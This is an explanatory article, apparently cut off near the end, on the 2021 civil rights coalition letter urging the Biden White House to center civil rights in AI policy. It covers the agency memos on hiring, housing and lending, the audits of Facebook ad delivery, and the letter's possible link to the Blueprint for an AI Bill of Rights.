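# The 2021 civil rights coalition letter on the Biden administration's AI policy

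## What was the 2021 letter, who sent it, and what did it ask of the White House?

On July 13, 2021, 27 American civil rights, civil liberties and technology groups sent the White House a letter about artificial intelligence (AI). President Joe Biden had promised on his first day in office, that January, to advance racial equity across the whole federal government. The groups argued that his officials were making AI policy as though the promise did not apply to it, and they asked for three changes. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published the letter as *Centering Civil Rights in Artificial Intelligence and Technology Policy* (2021).

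Eric Lander, the first addressee, directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science. Alondra Nelson was his deputy, and Lynne Parker ran the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office, which coordinates federal work on AI. The letter came with three memos to federal agencies on discrimination in hiring, housing and financial services. On October 27, 2021, a larger group sent a follow-up letter to the White House Domestic Policy Council.

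### The harm the groups had in mind

Olga Akselrod, an ACLU lawyer and one of the two contacts for the July letter, published *How Artificial Intelligence Can Deepen Racial and Economic Inequities* the same day (Akselrod, 2021). It describes landlords who screen tenants with algorithms that draw on eviction and criminal records. Those records contain many errors and reflect old racial disparities, so the software rejects people who could pay the rent. Akselrod also cited lenders whose AI tools had overcharged borrowers of color and employers whose screening software put disabled applicants at risk.

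Under American civil rights law, a rule or tool that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful even without proof of intent. This is called disparate impact. *EEOC Big Data Comments*, which the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, another of the July letter's organisers, had sent five years earlier to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces job discrimination law, gives an example. Suppose hiring software learns that people with short commutes stay in a job longer, and ranks applicants accordingly. Even with no information about race, it may mark down people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods, who are disproportionately people of color. Under employment law, the employer can defend the practice by showing that the job calls for it, but the applicants can still win if the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative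 that serves the same purpose.

### The senders

The ACLU, the Leadership Conference and Upturn head the list of signatories, and the other 24 follow in alphabetical order. That order and the two contacts, Akselrod and Upturn's then executive director, Harlan Yu, suggest who organised the letter. Upturn's web version, *Proposals for the Biden Administration to Address Technology's Role in Discrimination*, carries the names of Yu, Aaron Rieke and Natasha Duarte, and credits the same three organisations and their coalition with sending the letter.

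The ACLU said in a later letter to Vice President Kamala Harris, *Centering Equity, Safety, and Non-Discrimination in an Executive Order on AI* (2023), that it fights for individual rights in courts, legislatures and communities. The Leadership Conference is a coalition of more than 240 national organisations (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, 2026). Upturn is a much smaller research and advocacy group that studies how institutions use technology on the people they make decisions about. Digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation joined these three, as did older civil rights bodies such as the Anti-Defamation League, the National Fair Housing Alliance, an association of criminal defence lawyers and one political party, the Working Families Party.

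Many of these groups had worked together before. On February 27, 2014, the Leadership Conference and 13 partners released the *Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data* (2014), "big data" being the term of the day for large-scale collection and analysis of personal information. There were five principles:

- stop high-tech profiling;
- ensure fairness in automated decisions;
- preserve constitutional principles, such as search warrants;
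- give individuals more control over their personal information;
- protect people from inaccurate data.

The 14 organisations behind the 2014 work wanted computerised decisions about jobs, health, education and lending to be judged by their effect on real people, a standard known as disparate impact. Nine of them also signed the July letter, some under a newer name or through a sister body. Upturn contributed to the 2014 work through its founders' earlier firm, Robinson + Yu, which advised the coalition on technical matters, as David Robinson recalled in the Leadership Conference's *New Report Highlights Where Big Data and Civil Rights Intersect* (2014).

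Barack Obama's White House cited the principles in its 2014 report on big data. John Podesta, who led that review, wrote in the cover letter that big data analytics could "eclipse longstanding civil rights protections" in fields such as housing, credit and employment. In July 2021, the signatories quoted that line to Biden's officials.

An updated version came out on October 21, 2020, and Open MIC's *Civil Rights Leaders Announce Principles to Protect Civil Rights and Technology* (2020) gives its text and 26 signatories. The updated version has six principles and a harder tone. The groups now asked for new legal protections, held that companies and governments should never deploy some surveillance technologies, and wrote that in many cases the best outcome was to keep automated tools out of high-stakes decisions. Eighteen of the 26, counting sister bodies, signed the July 2021 letter, whose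 closing paragraph comes almost word for word from the preamble of the 2020 principles. The letter leaves out the harder lines and does not call for a ban.

### What the White House offices could and could not do

Congress created OSTP in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2023). OSTP can bring agencies together, help run advisory bodies, publish papers and influence research priorities, but it cannot fine a landlord or write a hiring rule.

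The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has more leverage than the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). OMB can issue binding instructions to federal agencies, and one of its branches, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), reviews their significant draft regulations. The Domestic Policy Council coordinates the president's domestic agenda. The signatories sent copies of the July letter to Shalanda Young, the head of OMB, and Susan Rice, the head of the Domestic Policy Council, which was sensible because OSTP could do little on its own.

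The signatories reminded these officials of the racial equity promise in *Advancing Racial Equity and Support for Underserved Communities Through the Federal Government* (2021), better known as Executive Order 13985. An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch, and a later president can revoke it. Biden told each agency to assess whether its programmes and policies "perpetuate systemic barriers" for people of color and other underserved groups. The Domestic Policy Council was to coordinate this work, OMB had six months to report on methods for assessing equity, and agencies had 200 days to review selected programmes. Agencies were also to consult underserved communities and look for ways to work more with civil rights organisations.

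Those deadlines were July 20 and August 8, 2021, so the July letter arrived a week before the first. The signatories did not mention the dates, but they wrote before the review was finished, when it would be easier to widen.

The order had two gaps that mattered for AI. The terms "artificial intelligence" and "algorithm" do not appear in it, so the signatories were in effect asking OSTP to interpret it as covering technology it did not mention. Biden also only "strongly encouraged" independent agencies, including the EEOC, to comply.

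### The complaint

The signatories began with some praise for progress elsewhere in the administration. But they charged that it had no "public and proactive agenda" on AI and civil rights, and that agencies were still working under Donald Trump's AI policy.

Trump had set out that policy in February 2019 in Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It aimed to keep the United States ahead in AI, partly by reducing barriers to its use. The order mentions civil liberties and privacy several times, but never civil rights or discrimination. It also required OMB to tell agencies how to approach regulating AI, which OMB did in November 2020 in memorandum M-21-06.

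That memorandum, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* by OMB director Russell Vought (2020), drew the signatories' sharpest criticism. It set out ten principles for agencies thinking about regulating AI in the private sector. Under the seventh, fairness and non-discrimination, agencies "should consider" whether an AI application produces discriminatory outcomes and whether it might reduce discrimination compared with the human process it replaces. The signatories acknowledged that the memorandum covered discrimination, but objected that Vought neither recognised the full extent of the danger nor gave it priority.

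The memorandum's wording supports them. It told agencies that they "should consider" fairness but "must avoid" actions that needlessly hamper AI, as well as a precautionary approach that holds AI to an impossibly high standard. Vought told agencies to think about new regulation only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary, and suggested waivers and pilot programmes as alternatives. The memorandum also went to independent regulators, which Biden's equity order only encouraged to comply. Brookings, a Washington think tank, published a broadly similar assessment, *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*, though it found the guidance reasoned and its scope reasonable.

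The claim that these documents constrained agencies is harder to judge. M-21-06 did not forbid civil rights rules, and Vought's instructions applied only as far as the law permitted. The signatories feared that in practice OIRA, with its small staff, would read the memorandum in a way that slowed new rules, but they gave no example of a rule already slowed this way. Still, Biden had left the AI orders standing when he could have withdrawn them. In Executive Order 13985, he revoked two other Trump orders, one on diversity training and one on the teaching of history.

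Trump's third AI document was more favourable to the coalition's cause, but the July letter mentions it only in a footnote. In Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020), Trump told agencies to respect civil rights in their own use of AI, to publish inventories of that use, and to monitor their systems. The order exempted defence and national security systems. It gave OMB 180 days, until June 1, 2021, to post a roadmap for further guidance. Six weeks later, the signatories wrote that there had been no public follow-up. The coalition therefore objected both that Biden had kept the Trump guidance it disliked and that, as far as it could see, he had not acted on the more useful order.

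The rest of the complaint was about who sat on the government's AI bodies. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on AI and defence, published its final report in March 2021. The signatories said the commissioners were mostly technologists, business leaders and academics. They had acknowledged civil rights concerns and made some recommendations, but had not insisted on safeguards as "a threshold condition" for government use of AI. Such a condition would bar an agency from using a system without the safeguards.

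The signatories also wrote that the National AI Research Resource Task Force, which was planning a shared national pool of computing power and data for AI researchers, lacked "any civil rights representation". *The Biden Administration Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (2021), published a month before the letter, lists 12 members. They came from OSTP, the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy, the federal standards institute, four universities, Google, the data company DefinedCrowd and the Allen Institute for AI, and one was a retired computer scientist formerly of IBM. None came from a civil rights organisation. Parker, one of the three recipients of the July letter, co-chaired the task force.

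The signatories also claimed that no member's work had focused on algorithmic bias, civil rights or accountability. A list of the members' employers cannot settle that, since it does not show what they study. The complaint did not mention that the task force's assignment included recommending requirements for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The task force's design partly explains its membership. It drew equally on government, academia and private organisations, as the White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report* (2023) records, and so had no seats set aside for advocacy groups. But OSTP and the National Science Foundation could have included an advocacy group as a private organisation.

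### The three demands

The signatories first asked OSTP to help the Domestic Policy Council, OMB and the agencies identify how government policy on AI maintains barriers for people of color and other underserved groups. They borrowed the language of Executive Order 13985 but added the word "inaction", so the request would cover an agency that had never examined tenant-screening software, even if it used no AI itself. They then asked OSTP to help agencies develop new policies, regulations, enforcement activities and guidance to remove the barriers.

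The agency memos are part of this demand because they contain the specific proposals the letter lacks. A smaller set of groups backed each memo, and the signatories noted that not all of them endorsed every recommendation. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which signed the letter, listed the housing department, the consumer finance bureau and the labor and justice departments among the recipients.

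The second demand was that civil rights organisations, consumer advocates and members of affected communities take part through both public comment periods and membership of commissions, task forces and advisory boards. The groups already submitted comments. Two weeks earlier, Akselrod wrote, many of them had answered the financial regulators' request for information on AI, a formal notice inviting public comment. As task force members, they could help choose the questions instead of only responding to those chosen by others.

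The signatories singled out the National AI Advisory Committee. The White House had announced in June that it would soon set up the committee and call for nominations. The perspectives it listed as wanted included labor, education, research and startups, but not civil rights. In November 2021 the ACLU (2021) and seven other groups pressed Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, who was to choose the members, on this omission.

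Third, the signatories demanded that federal spending on AI research include "significant and immediate investment" in research on anti-discrimination measures and on ways AI could advance equity. They also wanted investment in strategies to make the technology industry more diverse. They gave no dollar figure and named no funding programme.

All three demands are similarly vague. Apart from the advisory committee, the July letter contains no deadline, budget or named regulation for judging the administration's performance later. OSTP had no regulatory power, so it could hardly have promised much more than help, seats and attention to research. But the vagueness also meant that OSTP could partly meet each demand without any landlord, lender or employer having to change its software.

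### The October letter

The follow-up letter went to Susan Rice, who had been copied on the July letter as director of the Domestic Policy Council. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2021) led the follow-up alone, and 84 organisations signed, including the Leadership Conference itself. (The web version, *Letter to Ambassador Rice on Civil Rights and AI*, runs two names together on one line, so there appear to be 83.) Of the 27 July signatories, 23 signed again, a couple of them through sister organisations. The four that did not were the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the privacy centre at Georgetown Law, the Filipina Women's Network and the Working Families Party.

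Most of the new signatories came from outside technology policy, including the NAACP, the Communications Workers of America, the Southern Poverty Law Center, disability and LGBTQ organisations, and religious bodies. They broadened the letter's support, but the 84 signatures did not represent 84 separate initiatives. The Leadership Conference is a coalition, and people from six of the other July signatories, including the ACLU, sat on its board.

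Rice's office was arguably the better recipient, since Biden had put it in charge of coordinating the equity programme. The demand for agency assessments carried over with little change, and the one on research funding with almost none. The demand for consultation now included labor organisations but no longer mentioned seats on commissions and advisory boards, which had been its most concrete part.

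In the fourth demand, which was new, the signatories asked Rice to work with agencies so that federal and federally funded programmes comply with anti-discrimination law when they use AI. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, color or national origin in any programme that receives federal funds, a category that includes most public schools, hospitals and police departments. This demand rested on an existing legal duty, whereas the July demands had mostly concerned assessment, representation and research.

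The signatories repeated, nearly word for word, their central charge that the administration had no "public and proactive agenda" for dealing with AI's effects on civil rights and that the Trump orders remained in effect. This time they acknowledged in a footnote that some agencies were taking important separate steps, though without a strategy for the whole government. They cited four examples. Two predated the July letter: a housing discrimination case against Facebook, which they dated to 2018, before Biden took office, and an April 2021 Federal Trade Commission post on fairness in AI. The other two were a September 2021 Justice Department memorandum on reviewing its enforcement of Title VI and an October 8 article in *Wired* in which Lander and Nelson, two of the July letter's three recipients, called for a bill of rights for an AI-powered world.

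## What did the coalition ask agencies to do about hiring, housing and lending?

The ACLU published three agency memos with the July letter. Only seven of the letter's 27 signatories signed any of them, as did three organisations that had not signed the letter. The other 20 signatories may well have agreed with the memos' proposals, but they did not commit themselves to the details.

Five groups signed all three memos: the ACLU, the Center for Democracy & Technology, Georgetown Law's privacy centre, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and Upturn.

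| Memo | Addressed to | Other signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | EEOC; Department of Labor and its contractor compliance office; Justice Department's Civil Rights Division | American Association of People with Disabilities; Bazelon Center for Mental Health Law; Leadership Conference |
| Housing | Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD); Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB); Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Civil Rights Division and its housing section | National Consumer Law Center; National Fair Housing Alliance |
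| Financial services | CFPB; Federal Reserve; Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation; National Credit Union Administration; Comptroller of the Currency; Federal Housing Finance Agency; HUD; FTC; Civil Rights Division | National Consumer Law Center; National Fair Housing Alliance |

Unlike OSTP, these agencies could investigate companies, take them to court or write rules for them. The memos relied on existing laws, so the agencies could act without waiting for Congress.

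### Hiring

Job applicants seldom know enough about the software that rejects them to file a complaint. The EEOC acknowledged the general problem in 2016. In January 2021, it told Senator Michael Bennet that it had not acted on any complaints about new hiring technology.

The groups wanted the EEOC to stop depending on complaints. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, lets the agency conduct and publish technical studies, but it had not used that power to find out which hiring tools employers were adopting. A commissioner can also file a charge under Title VII or the Americans with Disabilities Act without waiting for a complaint, and the agency can start its own investigations into age discrimination and unequal pay.

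The Labor Department's contractor compliance office already picked several thousand federal contractors a year for routine audits, but it did not ask them how they selected workers. The groups wanted each employer to list its selection procedures for every type of job, explain how it checks them for adverse impact, and describe the alternatives it offers disabled applicants. They also wanted the office to publish more of what it learned. Because the audits already existed, these were probably among the easiest hiring demands to carry out.

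The coalition asked for a formal rewrite of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which employers and software vendors use to judge whether a hiring test is fair and valid. The guidelines, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, before the Americans with Disabilities Act, do not cover disability or age discrimination. In the meantime, the coalition wanted EEOC guidance on how vendors and employers should test their hiring tools.

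A hypothetical hiring tool illustrates the coalition's concern. It passes 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from another. Under the Guidelines' "four-fifths" rule of thumb, a pass rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact. Here the second group's rate is only 67% of the first's, so the employer may have to justify the tool.

One way to do that is to show that people with higher scores tend to do better at work. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that the vendor scores 200 current employees. Of the 100 with high scores, 70 have good ratings from their supervisors, compared with 50 of the 100 with low scores. That is a correlation of about 0.2, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

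But suppose the software has learned to score applicants higher if their résumés mention golf, and the supervisors are golfers who rate other golfers generously. Golf then predicts ratings even though it has nothing to do with the job. If fewer people in the second group play golf, the tool screens them out for a reason unrelated to their work, and the employer can still cite the correlation in its defence. Machine learning makes this more likely because it finds whatever predicts the outcome, whether or not anyone can explain why.

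The groups described this as a risk in how people might interpret the Guidelines, not as an established loophole. Rejected applicants could also still argue that the employer had refused a less discriminatory alternative, but they would need to know what the tool measured. The EEOC has since moved away from the rewrite. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that in October 2026 the agency sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring.

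The four-fifths calculation also depends on who counts as an applicant. Under the contractor office's Internet Applicant Rule, a person must have expressed interest in a job and shown the basic qualifications. Recruiters now search databases of people who never applied, and it was unclear whether those people counted. People who gave up because an online test did not work with a screen reader were not counted. If software removes people before anyone counts them, the pass rates cover only those who remain. The groups therefore wanted the count to include everyone the software screened and anyone who withdrew because the process was inaccessible. They wanted the EEOC and the Justice Department to adopt the same rule.

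The groups also asked the EEOC to make employers record when they offered or refused accommodations to disabled applicants, and how often they then rejected those applicants. The groups suggested that employers offer everyone alternative assessments from the start, since a person who has to request one may have to reveal a disability.

### Housing

In 2016, HUD had warned landlords that a blanket refusal to rent to people with criminal records could not be justified under the Fair Housing Act. The groups wanted HUD to tighten that guidance and extend it to eviction records, other civil court records and credit reports. A landlord would have to show that a screening policy was necessary and narrowly tailored to a legitimate purpose.

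The coalition made an especially strong case on evictions. Landlords file about three million eviction cases a year, but few end with a landlord winning at trial. Many end in dismissal or in an agreement that lets the tenant stay and keep paying. A landlord who rejects anyone with an eviction filing is therefore often relying on an unproven accusation. Landlords also evict Black women at especially high rates. Better software would not solve this, because even an accurate record of a filing is weak evidence of whether someone will pay the rent.

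Some records are also wrong, so the groups asked the FTC and the CFPB to spell out what counts as carelessness under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers the accuracy of background reports. Their examples included matching people to court records by name alone, leaving out how a case ended, and reporting sealed records. They also wanted the FTC to study the tenant-screening industry under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency order companies to answer written questions about their business.

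HUD also requires local governments that receive its money to promote fair housing. The groups wanted HUD to advise those governments to shield court records from landlords and end digital surveillance of tenants.

The coalition asked HUD to develop ways of testing housing technology for disparate impact and to publish the methods and results. It said companies should audit their models from design to use, adopt less discriminatory alternatives, keep enough documentation for an outsider to check the work, and publish the audit reports. It wanted the audits to cover every protected group, including disabled people, since disability is the most common basis for fair housing complaints.

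### Who sees the ads

The groups also wanted HUD to make clear that an advertising platform can break the Fair Housing Act by how its algorithms deliver ads, even when the advertiser tries to reach everyone. Much of their evidence came from *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019). Two of the paper's six authors, Miranda Bogen and Aaron Rieke, worked at Upturn, so the coalition was relying partly on its own research.

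Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads. To isolate the platform's role, they ran ads at the same time, for the same audience and with the same bidding strategy, and changed only the content. Facebook does not report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers used public voter records from North Carolina to build audiences in which the white voters lived in one set of media markets and the Black voters in another. They could then estimate the racial makeup of each ad's viewers from Facebook's location figures.

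The researchers advertised 11 kinds of job, using five images for each. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies. For housing ads, the estimated Black share ranged from 51% for cheap houses for sale to over 72% for luxury rentals. This pattern does not fit a simple stereotype, and the researchers could not say which features of the ads caused it.

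The skew seems to come from Facebook's software rather than users' clicks. In another test, the team used photographs that were 98% transparent, so people saw only a white square. Among all US users, the audience was still about 60% men for ads with stereotypically masculine photographs and about 45% men for ads with feminine ones. The software was apparently classifying the images and predicting who would be interested. Budgets also affected who saw the ads. The audience was over 55% men for ads with very low budgets and under 45% men for those with high budgets, probably because women cost more to reach.

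The study shows only how Facebook delivered one team's ads in 2019, and the authors did not claim that all housing or job ads followed the same pattern. They also distinguished skew from unlawful discrimination. A platform might argue, for instance, that more men than women are qualified for a particular job. Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann took account of qualifications in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), which the housing memo also cites. They still found a gender skew on Facebook but none on LinkedIn, which suggests that a large job-advertising platform can avoid it.

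In June 2022, Facebook's owner, Meta, settled a federal housing case over its ads. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*, Meta paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty, and built a "Variance Reduction System" to reduce demographic skew in housing ads. The system adjusts Meta's bids while an ad is running to make its audience demographically closer to the people eligible to see it. The Justice Department said court oversight would last until June 27, 2026. Because the parties settled, the court did not rule on whether a platform is liable for its delivery algorithm, which the groups had wanted HUD to clarify.

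Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system by running 36 pairs of identical ads, with the system switched on for only one ad in each pair. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the skew was above the settlement's 10% threshold without the system and below it when the system was on. But the ads run with the system reached about 10% fewer people on average, and the cost per person was 12% higher.

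Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it had much less effect. Black users made up 60–65% of those shown an ad for a hair product without the system, 43–44% when the researchers labelled it as a housing ad, and 55–60% when they labelled it as a job or credit ad. This was a small test of one ad on three audiences, but the likely explanation is that the settlement set binding targets only for housing. Ads for other kinds of opportunity had no such protection. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) examined one of these kinds, and Imana and colleagues cite its evidence of bias in ads for colleges.

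### Lending

The rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act already required lenders to avoid unjustified disparate impact. The groups wanted regulators to say what lenders must do to comply when they use complex models to make decisions.

The groups first asked for "model risk", the term bank supervisors use for the danger that a faulty model will cause losses, to include discriminatory or inequitable outcomes for consumers. A model can make money for a bank while unfairly turning down Black borrowers, and an examiner who looks only for losses would miss that. On July 1, 2021, 44 organisations had already made this argument to five financial regulators. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Leading Civil Rights, Consumer, and Technology Advocates Urge the Federal Financial Regulators* (2021), they called the new definition the most important step towards non-discrimination.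 They also asked the regulators to hire specialist staff and publish an action plan.

The lending memo's signatories wanted tests to cover the loans people got as well as the data that went into the model. Either a third party or an independent team inside the bank would run the tests, and regulators would do their own. Lenders would also look for less discriminatory alternatives. Two models can predict defaults almost equally well while rejecting different people, so a lender can sometimes choose the fairer one with little loss of accuracy. The groups acknowledged that this search had few established standards and asked the CFPB to help develop them.

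To test outcomes by race, a lender has to know or estimate each borrower's race, and the law generally stops it from asking, except in mortgage lending. The groups were willing to use inferred data and wanted the CFPB to improve its method, which estimates race from surname and address. Errors in such methods can affect some people more than others.

Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, worked with a state agency whose Google ads for small-business support were reaching more men than women. Google labels users as male, female or unknown, and people in the unknown group are more likely to be poor or non-binary. Separate campaigns for men and women would have left this group out. Corpus and Koenecke designed a budget that included it, and this reduced the skew at a lower cost than finer targeting would have. A fair lending test can likewise miss people if it covers only borrowers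 whom the method can classify with confidence.

The groups also wanted lenders to use new kinds of data, within limits. Conventional credit scores reflect past discrimination, and Black and Latino consumers are less likely to have a score. Bank records of deposits and withdrawals could help these consumers show that they can repay, if they choose to share them. The groups were much warier of web searches, social media and the college a person attended, which can stand in for race or class.

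The groups also asked regulators to encourage special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders consider race, national origin or sex to help people shut out of the credit market. Many lenders feared being sued, so the groups wanted the CFPB and other agencies to agree on clear standards. The memo's last demand, which had less to do with AI, was for the CFPB to restore a requirement it had dropped in July 2020 that payday lenders check whether borrowers could afford to repay.

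### Are audits enough?

All three memos rely heavily on testing and auditing, which some civil rights groups doubted could work. On August 26, 2021, 20 organisations wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, about its draft guidance on AI bias. They included the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Legal Aid Society of New York City. None of the 20 had signed the July letter or the memos.

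*Comment of 20 Civil Rights and Community-Based Organizations* (2021) argued that flaws in design and data cause only a small part of the harm, though it agreed that technical fixes were important. Its main example was policing. Crime data reflects where officers choose to patrol, so no technique can extract an unbiased dataset from it. Officers also edit photographs before running them through facial recognition, which a laboratory test would never detect. The groups called monitoring after deployment "woefully inadequate" and said NIST had skipped the most important question, whether anyone should build the technology at all.

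The memos answer part of this criticism well. Their signatories largely agreed with the critics that eviction records come from an unfair process, and they proposed restricting the use of those records instead of correcting them statistically. Testing actual loan decisions also addresses some of the gap between laboratory results and real life. But those results come only after a lender has turned people down, and the critics wanted the evidence before anyone used the technology on vulnerable communities.

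The memos give little guidance on whether to use a technology at all. Apart from tenant surveillance, they do not propose ruling out any type of system, and searching for less discriminatory alternatives mostly means comparing one model with another. But the critics' objection is weaker here than in policing, because employers and lenders have to choose among applicants somehow, and human judgement can discriminate too.

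The Meta settlement suggests that the bigger problem with audits may be who does them and what they measure. Outside researchers found the skew in Facebook's ads without access to its internal data, so audits can detect discrimination. But the settlement's official reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, only checks the calculations, using summary figures that Meta supplies. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Imana and colleagues point out that the settlement counts how often an ad appears, not how many people see it. An ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as balanced.

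They recommend that reviewers run their own test ads, as the researchers did. The housing memo's proposals would make such outside checks easier, because companies would keep detailed records and publish their audits. The lending memo's standard is weaker on outside checks because a bank could meet it with an independent team of its own employees, though regulators would still run their own tests.

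## How is the letter connected to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights?

In October 2022, fifteen months after the July 2021 letter, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a white paper on how governments and companies should design and use automated systems. The Blueprint gave civil rights the central place in AI policy that the coalition had asked for. Two of the letter's three recipients had started the project, and 14 of the 27 signatories appear in OSTP's record of the consultation. But the Blueprint's endnotes do not cite the letter, and the evidence that the letter led to the Blueprint is circumstantial.

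### From the letter to the Blueprint

Eric Lander and Alondra Nelson announced the project in *Wired* on October 8, 2021, 12 weeks after the coalition wrote to them. In *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World*, Lander and Nelson (2021) argued that Americans had adopted a Bill of Rights to guard against a powerful government and now needed one to guard against powerful technologies. They suggested a right to know when AI influences a decision that affects someone's civil rights, and a right to recourse when an algorithm does harm. They also suggested freedom from pervasive surveillance and from AI that nobody has carefully audited for accuracy and bias. They wrote that the government might enforce these rights by adopting new laws or refusing to buy products that violated them.

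On the same day, OSTP issued a request for information on biometrics, technologies that identify people or infer things about them from their faces, voices or movements. The coalition does not seem to have considered this an answer to its letter. In a footnote to the October letter, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights summed up the *Wired* article as "OSTP researching biometric information".

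On November 10, OSTP announced a series of public events. It then co-hosted six panel discussions on consumer rights, criminal justice, equal opportunity, democratic values, social welfare and health care. It also held two listening sessions on biometrics for more than 300 people in all, and met privately with companies and advocacy groups.

The coalition wrote again on July 5, 2022, three months before the Blueprint came out, to Nelson, Susan Rice and others about a new interagency committee. The ACLU's *Recommendations to the Interagency Policy Committee on AI and Equity* (2022) names no individual signatories, only "a working group" of civil rights and technology organisations, with a contact at the Leadership Conference. The working group linked twice to the July 2021 letter for its detailed proposals on housing and hiring. It also urged the White House to "leverage the AI Bill of Rights"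 by having the committee coordinate agencies' work on the principles. So by then the coalition knew the Blueprint was coming and was planning to use it to get the agency action it had wanted since 2021.

### Did the letter lead to the Blueprint?

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published lists of the panellists, the 130 responses to its request for information and the outside groups it met. The count below is based on checking each July signatory against all three lists. It includes signatories that employed a panellist but excludes separate affiliates, such as the ACLU's New York branch.

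| Where the group appears | July signatories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Responses and meetings | ACLU; Center for Democracy & Technology; Georgetown Law's privacy centre; Color Of Change; Data & Society; Lawyers' Committee; Leadership Conference; National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers; Upturn | 9 |
| Responses only | Electronic Frontier Foundation; National Fair Housing Alliance; New America's Open Technology Institute | 3 |
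| Meetings only | Movement Alliance Project | 1 |
| Panel only | MediaJustice | 1 |
| None of the lists | The other signatories | 13 |

Twelve groups were respondents, ten took part in meetings, and three had panellists, including Upturn and the defence lawyers' association. Counting each group only once gives a total of 14.

The responses are weak evidence of influence, because anyone could send one and the request was about biometrics, which had little to do with tenant screening or lending. The meetings are better evidence, because OSTP held some of them specifically to gather ideas for the Blueprint. But OSTP did not record which ones, and the signatories account for only ten of the 56 entries on the meeting list, which also includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and the US Chamber of Commerce. The facial recognition company Clearview AI answered the request for information, and the chief executive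 of ID.me, which sells identity checks to governments, spoke on a panel. Participation alone is therefore no better evidence of the coalition's influence on the Blueprint than of industry's.

The panel on equal opportunity is the closest link to the agency memos. Its moderator was Jenny Yang, head of the Labor Department's contractor compliance office and one of the people to whom the coalition had addressed its hiring memo. The six panellists included a tenant organiser and Upturn's Natasha Duarte, whose name is on Upturn's web version of the proposals. According to OSTP's summary, some panellists objected that old eviction and criminal records were keeping people out of housing, which was also a main complaint of the housing memo. In the Blueprint, OSTP then called for strict limits on reusing such data. However, OSTP did not identify the panellists who raised the objection in its summary,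 so it is unclear whether Duarte was one of them.

None of the Blueprint's 115 endnotes cites the July letter or the coalition's earlier civil rights principles. At least eight cite other work by signatories or a sister organisation, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology's research on exam software that flags disabled students as suspicious. OSTP also cited an article by Upturn's Miranda Bogen for the skew she and her co-authors had found in Facebook ads for cashier and taxi jobs. OSTP clearly knew and used the signatories' research, but it could have done so without the letter.

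The officials' accounts do not establish how the letter and the Blueprint are connected. Lander and Nelson cited well-known failures, such as wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, but did not mention the coalition. In the Blueprint, OSTP placed its principles alongside international AI principles from 2019, Trump's order on the government's own use of AI, Biden's racial equity order and a 1973 government report on computerised records. Sorelle Friedler, an OSTP official who presented the Blueprint at a Washington event in December 2022, said she was "in no way claiming that we are breaking new ground". Harlan Yu, one of the July letter's two contacts, was on the same panel. Neither mentions the letter in the transcript, Brookings' *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022).

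OSTP had probably settled on the Blueprint's wide scope before the working group's July 2022 memo, which asked the administration to look beyond AI because older tools such as credit scores can do the same harm. In November 2021, OSTP had already invited the public to help create "A Bill of Rights for an Automated Society". The Blueprint came out three months after the memo and applied to any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services.

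The rights that Lander and Nelson suggested in *Wired* match most of the Blueprint's five headings, so the later consultation probably changed the details more than the outline. If the July letter shaped the basic idea, it must have done so in the 12 weeks before the article appeared, which is possible because Lander and Nelson had both received it. But Biden's equity order influenced both the letter and the Blueprint, which may explain some of the resemblance. The letter was probably one of several pressures on OSTP, and its signatories had more visible influence later, through their research and their part in the consultation.

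### How closely do the texts match?

OSTP set out five principles:

- **Safe and effective systems:** developers should consult affected people, test a system before using it and keep monitoring it.
- **Algorithmic discrimination protections:** systems should treat people equitably.
- **Data privacy:** people should have control over their data, and systems should collect only what they need.
- **Notice and explanation:** people should know when an automated system is in use and why it reached its result.
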